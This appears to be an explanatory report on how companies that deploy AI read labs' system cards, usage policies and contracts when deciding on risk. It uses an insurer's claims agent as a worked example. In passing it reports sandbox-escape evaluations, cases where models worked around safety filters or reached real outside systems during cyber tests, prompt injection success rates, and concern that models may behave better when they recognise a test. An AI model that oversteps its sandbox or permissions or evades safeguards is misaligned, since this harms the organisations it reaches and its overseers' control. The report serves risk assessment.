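# How companies that deploy AI models turn a lab's safety claims into risk decisions

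## The parties, the documents and the decision

Most organisations that use advanced AI do not build it. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and offer them to others. Before a bank, a hospital or a software firm uses one of these models to answer customers, summarise files or write code, someone there has to decide whether the model is safe enough for the job and what limits to put on it. Much of the evidence for this decision comes from the company that trained the model and wants to sell it.

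A lab, or provider, is a company that trains a model and offers it to others. A deployer is a company that uses the model in its own work or products and is responsible for the results. A safety claim is a statement by the lab that a model does something harmful, does not do it, or cannot do it. The claim holds under certain conditions, which the lab may or may not state.

### From the lab to the deployer

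Other companies often stand between the lab and the deployer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. Chip makers supply cloud companies, cloud companies rent computing power to labs, and labs supply models to the firms that build applications for businesses and consumers. Many firms fill several of these roles at once, and responsibility for harm is split among them. The map leaves out private deals and is densest around the large labs, so it probably covers deployers least well.

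A deployer can often get the same model in different ways, and its choice determines whose promises it receives. For example, a company can contract with Anthropic directly for its Claude models or rent them through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers many labs' models. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic remains the seller of Claude there and the customer accepts Anthropic's terms, whereas AWS itself sells the Qwen models that Alibaba trained.

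A company can also buy from an integrator, a software vendor that builds a product on a lab's model. Microsoft offers Claude inside its Copilot office assistant and treats Anthropic as a subprocessor, a supplier that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft's terms govern this use, and customers can no longer accept Anthropic's separate terms. In January 2026 Microsoft began switching Claude on by default for most commercial customers outside the EU, the European Free Trade Association and the UK. Berry (2026) reports that OpenAI became a subprocessor for some Copilot services in June 2026, so requests can now go to computers that OpenAI runs. Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors, but a customer who doesn't watch it for changes may get a new lab's model through a default setting, with no purchase to prompt a review and no contract with the lab.

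Deployers also know less about a model the further they are from the lab. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the firms using a model know best what they want from it and how a failure would hurt them, but may not know of weaknesses that someone further up the chain has already found. They cannot easily look for these weaknesses themselves, because a developer cannot probe a rented model as it would its own. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines this limit for firms that must explain their systems' predictions. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how applications built around one model's peculiarities become expensive to move to another. This makes the first decision more important, since a deployer that changes its mind a year later will pay more to switch.

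### What each document is for

Labs describe their models in two kinds of card, of which the model card is the older. Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed it in 2019 as a short description of a model's intended use, performance and limits. Model cards became standard on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can download open-weight models, but often with little detail. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models there. All but two had a card, and about three quarters had a safety-specific field, but the safety passages often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or observed failure.

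Frontier labs publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and cover a model's tests, safeguards and remaining risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that labs use the two names loosely, and the contents overlap. The word "system" can mislead a buyer, because a lab's card covers the model and the lab's own safeguards but cannot cover the tools, data and instructions that a deployer will add later. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without a car around it, and argues that adopters need to know the risks of the whole vehicle.

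Anthropic publishes a system card with each release to set out the model's capabilities and safeguards and Anthropic's decision to release it, and buyers are not the card's main readers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, has strengthened this orientation by requiring large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which they may do inside a system card. Catastrophic here means contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The statute uses "deploy" to mean a lab making a model available to others.

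A model can comfortably pass a lab's threshold for release and still be a poor choice for an insurer that wants to automate claims, because the lab and the insurer assess different risks. The lab considers whether the model would add too much danger to the world, whoever uses it, while the insurer considers whether the model will pay the wrong person.

The EU AI Act's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that a lab must tell companies that build its model into their own systems: the intended tasks, the acceptable uses, the input and output formats, the means of integration, and information on the training data. The list does not include safety test results. The lab owes the listed information to the company that integrates the model, so a deployer that buys the finished product depends on what the integrator passes on.

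The usage policy sets out what customers may do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains prohibitions that apply to everyone, extra requirements for uses that could seriously harm individuals, and guidelines for cases such as consumer chatbots and agents. It places duties on the deployer but does not guarantee how the model will behave.

A security attestation is a report by an outside auditor on a company's controls. Anthropic, for instance, keeps its SOC 2 Type II reports in an online centre for customers' security, legal and procurement teams. These reports examine how security controls worked over a period of months. They help a buyer judge whether the lab will look after the buyer's data, but they don't cover whether the model invents facts.

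The contract determines who bears the loss. Anthropic's terms for Claude on Bedrock, dated August 2025, make the customer responsible for judging whether outputs suit its use and where a person should review them. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and, apart from indemnities, limits each side's liability to the fees from the previous twelve months. The terms make the usage policy a binding condition of use but do not incorporate the system card, so a buyer should not assume that a statement in the card is a contractual promise.

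### Six types of safety claim

System cards mix very different kinds of statements. Sorting them by subject helps, because a test that supports one kind may be irrelevant to another. The examples below all come from Anthropic's September 2026 card.

| Type of claim | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | What the model could help a malicious person do | Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts whom a novel weapon requires |
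| Refusal of harmful requests | Whether the model declines when a user asks for something harmful | Mythos 5.1 gives undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| Resistance to prompt injection | Whether text hidden in material that the model reads can make it follow someone else's instructions | Mythos 5.1 is Anthropic's most robust model so far on one external benchmark |
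| The model's own conduct | Whether the model is honest and stays within its permissions | In Anthropic's internal use, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs |
| Reliability | How often the model's ordinary work is correct | Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives both more right and more wrong answers |
| Safeguards and company process | The filters, access rules and procedures around the model | Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a technique for defeating the safeguards, in Fable 5.1 |

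Several of these examples are unflattering, which is some reason to take the card seriously as evidence. They cover two products, and Anthropic states which one it tested in each case. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the numbers that training produces, but Fable 5.1 has extra filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. A buyer therefore has to check whether a good result comes from the model's trained behaviour or from a safeguard around it, and whether the product it is buying includes that safeguard.

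### The purchase decision

Large companies usually handle the purchase within third-party risk management, their process for assessing, contracting with and monitoring suppliers. The names and order of the stages vary by company. For example, an insurer's claims department might want an agent (a model that acts through software tools) to read customers' emails, look up their policies and pay small claims. An integrator sells the agent, which runs on a lab's model.

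At intake, the department describes the task, the data, the people affected and the underlying model. It can easily miss the model if the integrator's brochure lists only the integrator's own product. The insurer then classifies the use by how much depends on the model's output, which risk managers call materiality, and by how bad a mistake would be. Tidying meeting minutes would be in a low class, but paying claims would be in a higher one even if the model had good test scores, because the cost of a wrong payment depends on the insurer's business.

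The insurer uses the lab's claims to estimate how likely a mistake is. Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the risk of a use before any controls, from residual risk, the risk left once the controls are in place. Suppose that the agent handles 10,000 emails a month, that 0.5% of them end in a wrong payment, and that the average wrong payment is $400. The inherent risk is then 50 wrong payments, or $20,000 a month. If a human reviewer catches four out of five, the residual risk is $4,000. If the insurer took the 0.5% from the lab's reliability tests but the true rate on its own customers' emails is 2%, the inherent risk is $80,000 and the residual risk $16,000, with the reviewer still catching four out of five. The insurer may also treat a claim as a control. If it believes the model resists prompt injection, it may decide that it needs no separate defence against fraudulent emails. If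 the claim does not hold in this setting, the calculation will not show that a defence is missing.

During supplier review, the insurer collects the documents and sends out its own questions, though the answers may disappoint. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form of 23 questions that US state and local governments put to AI vendors. Of 39 completed forms, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure of performance without supplying a number. Interviews suggested that this was because officials wanted evidence for due diligence, while many vendors saw a chance to advertise. Officials had no certificate for a model's behaviour comparable to a security attestation, so they often relied on security attestations as a sign of general good practice. The forms were voluntary and many were public, so a large private buyer that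 signs a confidentiality agreement may well learn more. Some officials in the study also learned more by following up on vague answers.

Next, the insurer tests the agent. It might run the agent on last year's emails, compare its payments with those that staff made, and plant a few messages with hidden instructions. The insurer can use a lab's claim as a reason to test less or as a guide to what to test first. For example, if the lab admits that the model now declines fewer questions it cannot answer, the insurer can start with emails about unusual policies. It then uses the results to set conditions of use. It could cap the size of payments, require a person to approve anything above $200, or block the agent's access to medical records.

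A person or committee with the authority to accept the residual risk decides whether to approve the agent. They can approve it as proposed or with limits, such as letting it draft payments that staff then release. They can refuse if no affordable control reduces the risk enough, or defer the decision until the integrator supplies missing test results or a small pilot ends. Deferral is a real option only if the department is not already using the tool, which is another difficulty with models that come enabled by default.

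After approval, the insurer monitors errors, complaints and notices from its suppliers, and it reviews the file again at renewal. By then the lab may have replaced the model, the integrator may have changed its product, and the claims department may be using the agent for larger payments than first proposed. The lab's original safety claims and the insurer's original approval may therefore not cover the current model or the way it is used.

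Companies, regulators and researchers disagree about how much weight to give the lab's claims. Some think a buyer should rely on the lab's documents, since the lab knows the model best, and cover the remaining risk by contract. Sceptics think the buyer should retest the claims with its own data on the product it will use. Others would set limits according to the harm a failure could do, whatever the lab claims.

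## What a system card tells a buyer

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with one system card for both. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, which performs about as well as Fable 5.1 on most work, had come out seven weeks earlier. An insurer that wants an agent to pay small claims could build on Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, and both cards contain results that look relevant. To use a result, the insurer has to find out which product Anthropic tested, which safeguards were on, what the tasks were and how often the model failed.

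### Which product a result describes

Like the 5.1 pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic answers it with an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The filters block most biology research tasks, so a drug company that buys Fable 5.2 for research would get many of its answers from Opus 5. Mythos 5.2's results would not apply to those answers, so the company would need the Opus 5 card from July.

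For the 5.1 models, Anthropic decided test by test whether to run Fable or Mythos, and labelled each result with the model it used. Early in the card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards", but in the passage on testing it describes the model as having none. Anthropic probably tested the model without safeguards and gives vetted customers a version with some filters, but a Mythos customer would have to ask Anthropic to be sure. In the card for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic mislabelled figures in three sections as "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and corrected them two days after release.

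The model that a business rents can behave differently from the lab's own app. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, its chat app, the model handled harmful requests better because of safety instructions in the system prompt, which is the text that a company places ahead of each user's messages. Integrators write their own system prompts, so an insurer that buys an AI agent from one can't assume that the agent will behave as well as the app.

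### One result for each type of claim

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 has dangerous capabilities by giving people 16 hours to work on hard scientific problems with the model's help. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. In a second scenario, about rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5, but they never scored a report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of its threshold for help with novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed it.

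This conclusion is of little use to an insurer. A firm that wants help with scientific reading will learn more from a passing remark. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but poor at judging whether an idea was new, and it sometimes cited work that was only superficially relevant. The firm therefore knows to have an expert check claims that an idea is new.

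Anthropic tested which requests Opus 5.5 refuses when it works as an agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and when it operates a computer. The tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Of the models tested, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often. The insurer can infer that, without those safeguards, the model is more willing than its predecessors to help with both kinds of request, but not how often the finished product will help a malicious user, because that depends on which production safeguards the integrator's version includes.

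Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the card, Anthropic claims only that Opus 5.5 performed "similarly or better" on every prompt injection evaluation reported. This weaker claim is the one to put in a risk file. A buyer also needs to know where the model encountered the injected text. VentureBeat highlighted two results from Anthropic's card for the older Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model used a graphical interface and extended thinking, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and repeated attempts succeeded more often. The 5.1 card has separate results for coding, computer use and web browsing. An agent that reads customers' emails fits none of these exactly, so the insurer would have to pick the closest and treat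 its figure as a rough guide.

Reliability results are easiest to use when the test resembles the buyer's work. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already found and published. The model rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled. A software company could infer that Mythos would miss about one in ten known types of flaw, if its code resembles the test code. The rate doesn't measure how many false alarms the company's engineers would have to check. Some of the published flaws may also have been in the model's training data, which would make the score too optimistic for new code. A buyer can't easily rule this out, since Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, Anthropic also did not disclose the size, architecture or training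 methods of Mythos 5.

The final type of claim concerns safeguards. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. It says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic had acknowledged that Fable 5.1's filters would block some harmless requests out of caution. If Fable 5.1 blocked 200 of a company's requests each month, Fable 5.2 might block 90. That would be more convenient for the company's staff, but a drop in total blocks doesn't show how well the safeguards stop harmful requests. To judge that, a buyer needs to know what share of harmful requests get through.

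### What a 3.1% failure rate means

Claims about how a model behaves are the hardest to translate into a deployer's risk. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can work without reaching other systems, and recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5 in 39%.

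Anthropic built the scenarios to give the model a chance to fail, so the 3.1% rate applies only to runs in which a boundary already has a hole in it. To estimate how often its own agent will overstep its limits, the insurer has to multiply this rate by the number of runs in which its system leaves such a hole. Suppose the claims agent runs 10,000 times a month and can reach a stray password in 1% of runs. That gives it 100 opportunities, of which it would use about 3 at the 3.1% rate and 39 at Mythos 5's rate. If the insurer's engineers removed nine in ten of the stray passwords, the agent would have 10 opportunities a month, and at 3.1% it would use one about every three months.

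Even this estimate is rough. The real rate could be lower than 3.1% if routine claims give the agent little reason to look for a way around a restriction. It could be higher if a long job presents several openings, or if the model behaved better because it recognised the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) faults Anthropic for not estimating how much that recognition changes the results. A single percentage can also combine failures of very different severity. In external testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. An insurer would see it as far more serious if an agent used a live password to open customers' medical records.

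The comparison between models is more informative, provided that all three faced the same scenarios. A fall from 39% to 3.1% would be clear even with 50 scenarios per model, but reliably detecting a real difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would take roughly 120,000 per model. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the improvement in its headline. The improvement is good news for a customer who still uses Mythos 5, but a customer moving from Opus 5.5 has no reason to expect any improvement on this measure.

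A different way of counting gives a much smaller number. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that customers get. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything, and the search looked for much more serious events than the sandbox test did. Neither figure is a better estimate of how often the models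 fail in general. A buyer who sees one in a sales presentation should ask what Anthropic counted as a failure and how many of the runs could have produced one.

### Who did the testing

Anthropic ran most of the 5.1 evaluations itself, with outside testers contributing in some areas. Labs often mention these testers at launch, which a buyer may take as independent confirmation that the model is safe. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic names METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR (2026) studied the narrower question of whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. Its staff had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. They did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, and did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. METR received no payment. It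 drafted the summary in the card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version.

Outside testers may also see an unfinished model. METR (2026) dates its observations on Mythos 5.2 to September 23, almost seven weeks before release, and elsewhere calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early". It judged this version a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. That finding is useful to someone worried about the pace of AI research, but it gives the insurer no independent evidence about prompt injection or wrong payments.

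Anthropic's overall risk ratings have a similar limit. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 as low, but an agent with that rating could still make expensive mistakes every day. The *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document, gives the reasoning behind the rating. Much of its argument concerns Anthropic's internal use of its models, and Anthropic considers catastrophe from customers' use less likely than from its own. The report also lists reasons Anthropic could be wrong, for instance that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

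### What buyers often do not find

The most obvious omission is results for the buyer's own kind of work. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models has benchmarks for office documents, legal work, medical questions and several other professional tasks, but no section on insurance claims. The card is therefore more useful to a law firm than to an insurer, although a benchmark score is still better evidence of what the model can do than of which mistakes would hurt a client. Output quality also varies by language, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a company that serves customers in Polish should look for results in Polish, and may have to produce them itself.

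Sample sizes and error margins matter most when the numbers are small. In one test on Anthropic's launch page, Opus 5.5 cut a web app's loading times in 39 of 40 attempts. The observed failure rate was 2.5%, but with only 40 attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 13%. Likewise, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage exercise could reflect a true share anywhere from 57% to 93%. Anthropic gives error bars for some results, and a buyer should be suspicious of small differences that come without them. To meet its own standard of 95% confidence that its agent makes wrong payments on fewer than 0.5% of emails, the insurer would need to see about 600 representative emails in a row without an error.

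A buyer also needs results both with and without the lab's safeguards, because the difference shows how much protection would be lost if the product it buys lacks them. Anthropic has published some such paired results, including prompt injection rates for Opus 4.6.

Differences between the lab's app and the cloud platforms are harder to find. Anthropic measured the 55% fall in blocked requests on its own products (claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork). A company that uses Fable 5.2 through Amazon Bedrock would have to ask whether the same filters run there, whether a blocked request still goes to an older Opus model, and whether the software records the switch. If requests do switch models and the software doesn't record it, the company could evaluate a mixture of two models for weeks without realising it.

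Buyers also need notice when models and their system cards change. Anthropic published at least five system cards between June 9 and November 9, 2026, so a company that takes two months to approve a model may finish just as its replacement is released. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic revised the card's description of the safeguards on requests about developing frontier AI models. Under the revised version, a flagged request could go to an Opus model. A buyer who had saved the original file would have had an outdated description of the product within the week. It helps to record the card's date and the exact model version in the approval file, and to check for a changelog before relying on either.

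Other labs have often published less. The sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) fit within two pages, while Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models has about nine pages on prompt injection alone. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's shorter approach "stingy". In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he complains that Google described tests of Gemini 3 Pro without giving the results, and that Anthropic did the same in places, despite a card of 150 pages. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since then. A buyer comparing labs may judge the most open one to be the worst because it has published the most failures. The buyer should treat missing results as unknown and can ask the lab for them.

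### Cards for open-weight models

Chae and colleagues sampled 500 popular open-weight models in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had a usage policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the researchers did not count it because neither the models' cards nor their licences refer to it. Counting it would raise the share with a usage policy to about 40%.

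Popular models did not have more thorough cards. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model's documentation contained. The developer mattered much more. Meta and Google tended to use many of these keywords, while Alibaba tended to use few. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model with millions of downloads has well-documented risks, or that earlier users demanded that documentation.

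The study measures depth by counting words, which is an important limitation. The researchers searched for terms based on a list of risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found terms about information security in the documentation of 288 models, terms about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and terms about harmful bias in 183. These counts show only whether a developer mentioned a risk. A card that reports a careful bias test could receive the same credit as one that admits nobody tested for bias, so the documentation probably contains less useful safety information than the counts suggest.

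Chae and colleagues also note that developers often train a model partly on the outputs of another model and rarely disclose this in a standard way. A deployer then can't tell whether the model learned to refuse certain requests from its developer's own safety training or from somewhere else. About 61% of the models came under permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which give broad rights to use and modify a model. If the developer also publishes a list of forbidden uses, the list may conflict with the licence, and the buyer may not know whether it must follow the list.

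### What labs must disclose, and to whom

The law requires a lab to disclose only part of what a buyer wants to know, and often to someone other than the buyer.

| Rule | Who discloses | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Providers of general-purpose models | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical means of integration, information on training data |
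| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Fuller technical documentation, with evaluation results for models that pose systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | The public | Intended uses, restrictions on use, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | The purchasing agency | A model, system or data card, a usage policy and other documentation |

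Under the AI Act, regulators can obtain test results that an integrator has no automatic right to see. However, Article 53(1)(b) requires the documentation to give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which is a broader aim than the list in Annex XII. An integrator could use this wording to argue for more information. It can also ask for the Model Documentation Form from the EU's Code of Practice, which labs can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply. The form separates the entries meant for integrators from those meant for authorities. A European integrator that wants this information about Claude should contact Anthropic Ireland, which Anthropic identifies as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area.

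The strictest duties depend on the amount of computing used in training. As Chae and colleagues note, the thresholds are 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California, which leaves out many of the smaller models that companies download and run themselves. The basic duty to inform integrators also covers smaller general-purpose models, but the AI Act exempts models released under free and open-source licences unless they pose systemic risk. Voluntary documentation is often weakest in this exempt part of the market.

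In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-26-04, asking federal agencies to obtain model, system or data cards when they buy large language models. (Federal documents since October 2026 use the term Super Intelligence, or SI, for what the memo calls artificial intelligence.) The memo is mainly meant to check that models are truthful and politically neutral. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reports that the model is slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. An agency that wanted the model to answer questions about disability benefits would still have to ask the seller how often the answers are wrong.

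## The case for relying on the lab's documents and covering the rest by contract

Trade groups for banks and other financial firms argue that for many uses, running your own tests to fill gaps in a system card is not worth the cost, and that suppliers should be responsible for the parts of a system they control. A buyer who takes this view, such as an insurer, reads the lab's documents, accepts its claims unless there is a reason to doubt them, and uses contracts and insurance to deal with the remaining risk.

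### Why a buyer might not repeat the lab's tests

The lab has far better access to the model than any customer. It can remove the safeguards, compare unfinished versions, and search hundreds of millions of transcripts for a rare failure, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real systems. A customer may need permission even for a small test. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement forbids customers from bypassing its safety protections, so a bank that wants to try jailbreaks should get OpenAI's consent first.

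Repeating the same tests is also wasteful. In *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), the Consumer Bankers Association and three other US trade groups complain that banks of all sizes send the same suppliers nearly the same questions. They propose a "common app", a shared set of questions and evidence that regulators would accept as basic due diligence. More than 4,000 US banking organisations have to manage supplier risk. If half of them each spent $20,000 on the same prompt injection tests of the same model, they would spend $40 million, and the last bank would learn almost nothing that the first had not. One shared test costing $1 million could be much more thorough. Sharing only works for questions that have the same answer at every bank. The trade groups accept this, and want the common app to leave banks more time for questions that depend on how each bank uses the product.

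Many uses also have little at stake. ASIFMA (2026), an association of about 150 banks, asset managers and other firms in Asia's capital markets, commented on AI risk guidelines proposed by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). It argued that risk depends on how a firm uses AI and how much it relies on it, and that a complex model can be safe in a minor role. It asked MAS not to require firms to document how they select AI for low-risk uses, and to let small pilots move into deployment before all the testing is finished. This is convincing for a tool that tidies meeting minutes, because people who attended can correct the mistakes, and a month of testing would probably cost more than the mistakes. It is much less convincing for an agent that pays claims, and ASIFMA itself supports stricter oversight of high-impact uses.

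ASIFMA's other main principle is that duties should fall on whoever is best placed to carry them out. Providers would remain accountable for what they control and would supply attestations and certifications as evidence. MAS had proposed that firms run their own tests, called compensatory testing, to make up for a supplier's inadequate disclosures, and ASIFMA asked what "inadequate" means for a commercial model. Anthropic's 200-page card has no results on insurance claims, so it is inadequate for an insurer under a strict definition, though a card of that length would almost always be adequate under a loose one.

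The principle also supports some testing by the buyer. While the lab is best placed to find out whether a model can help make a weapon, the insurer can best test whether its agent misreads its own policies. The certificates that ASIFMA would rely on also need to cover how the product behaves, which security attestations do not.

### Bargaining power and the 2023 guidance

The four US trade groups based their report partly on a roundtable with banks, technology suppliers, and current and former regulators. Participants, including Anthropic, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, spoke on condition that their comments would not be attributed, and taking part did not mean endorsing the report. The groups represent banks and financial technology firms, which would benefit from lighter supervision, but their account of the market is plausible.

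According to the Consumer Bankers Association, a few cloud companies and AI developers now supply nearly all financial institutions. Banks cannot credibly threaten to leave, so large suppliers can refuse to provide test results or performance data. Trade groups want examiners to stop criticising banks for not obtaining information that no supplier will sell or give them.

Small banks are in the weakest position. *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, cites a Financial Stability Oversight Council warning that small firms have less power to negotiate, fewer resources for due diligence, and less ability to change suppliers. It also cites a survey in which the three largest providers of core banking software served more than 70% of US depository institutions in 2022. That figure does not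 cover AI labs, but many small banks will probably get AI through these providers.

Weak bargaining power is a good reason not to blame the bank, but it doesn't make the lab's claims more reliable. If the lab won't disclose how often its model invents an interest rate, the bank's customers face the same risk whether or not the bank asked.

The main US guidance on suppliers reflects this distinction. In their June 2023 interagency guidance on third-party relationships, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the OCC accept that different suppliers need different levels of oversight and that a bank may not get all the information it wants. If it doesn't, it should record what is missing, work out what risks follow, and consider how to reduce them. The bank remains responsible for what a supplier does on its behalf. Under this guidance, a bank can therefore rely on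 a lab, but it has to be explicit about what it doesn't know. For example, it might record that it has no results for customers who write in Spanish, and route their messages to staff until it does.

Banks use the guidance as leverage, because they can show a reluctant supplier the passage where regulators tell banks to ask. Some roundtable participants feared losing this leverage if regulators made the guidance more general. They pointed to the agencies' revised guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, which leaves out generative and agentic AI.

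The trade groups also suggest that banks report suppliers that refuse reasonable requests. Regulators could use the reports to decide which suppliers to examine under the Bank Service Company Act, which gives them some authority over companies that serve banks. This seems better than expecting less of banks, since it might produce the missing evidence. But it would be slow. Examiners have limited time, and it is unclear which technology companies the act covers.

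The trade groups also want a bank's direct duties to end with the companies it has contracts with. A bank that buys from an integrator would check that the integrator supervises its own suppliers, but would not examine the lab. This is practical, because the bank may have no right even to see the integrator's contract with the lab. But then nobody might test the finished product, because the lab tests the model without the integrator's tools, the integrator relies on the lab's model card, and the bank relies on the integrator. To avoid this, the bank can ask the integrator which of the lab's results it relied on and what it tested itself.

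The trade groups want banks that rely on documents to also monitor suppliers continuously and be able to switch off a failing system. They expect models to change too often for a single review before purchase to be enough, but they admit that the tools for continuous monitoring are still immature.

### What buyers ask in practice

There seems to be no good study of how many buyers read system cards. The available evidence comes from small groups and from people who sell advice.

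techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) reports that buyers rarely request model cards, mainly because most procurement staff don't know how to interpret them. techUK, a British trade association for technology companies, drew this from a half-day workshop in March 2026 with vendors, buyers, lawyers and consultants. The finding suggests a common problem but can't show how common it is. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026), a law firm's briefing for company boards, similarly observes that many organisations have vetted AI suppliers under their ordinary supplier policies, and recommends checks designed for AI.

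Kuehnert and colleagues studied US local government, interviewing nine people from vendors and ten public officials about the 23-question form described earlier, which covers a system's design, data, testing, performance and governance. The GovAI Coalition, the group of public agencies behind the form, mainly checks that vendors have completed it. Individual governments have to judge whether the answers are accurate, and often struggle to interpret them. The researchers recruited from coalition members and from agencies that were already evaluating or using AI, so typical buyers may well ask vendors for less.

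Data terms seem to receive more attention. *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026), an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, argues that rules on keeping and deleting data can matter more than benchmark scores, because a company's lawyers or security team can veto the better model. This is an editorial judgement, and the article doesn't measure how often such vetoes happen. Anthropic's arrangements also suggest that data terms get more attention. Its legal page offers to email customers when it changes its commercial terms, data processing addendum or usage policy, but doesn't include system cards in that list.

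Buyers may be sensible to concentrate on data, because labs make binding promises about it. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customers' content. OpenAI commits to a published set of security measures, and if it breaches them, it gives up its usual exclusion of indirect losses. A lawyer who asks about data can therefore get a promise the company can enforce, but one who asks about prompt injection will usually get only a test result. The danger is that the lawyer approves the contract and nobody else examines how the model behaves.

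### What the labs' contracts cover

The argument for covering the remaining risk by contract depends on what a buyer can recover when a lab's safety claim turns out to be wrong. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for customers who deal with Anthropic directly, with OpenAI's May 2025 agreement.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about the service | "As is", with no warranty that outputs are accurate | The service will materially match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
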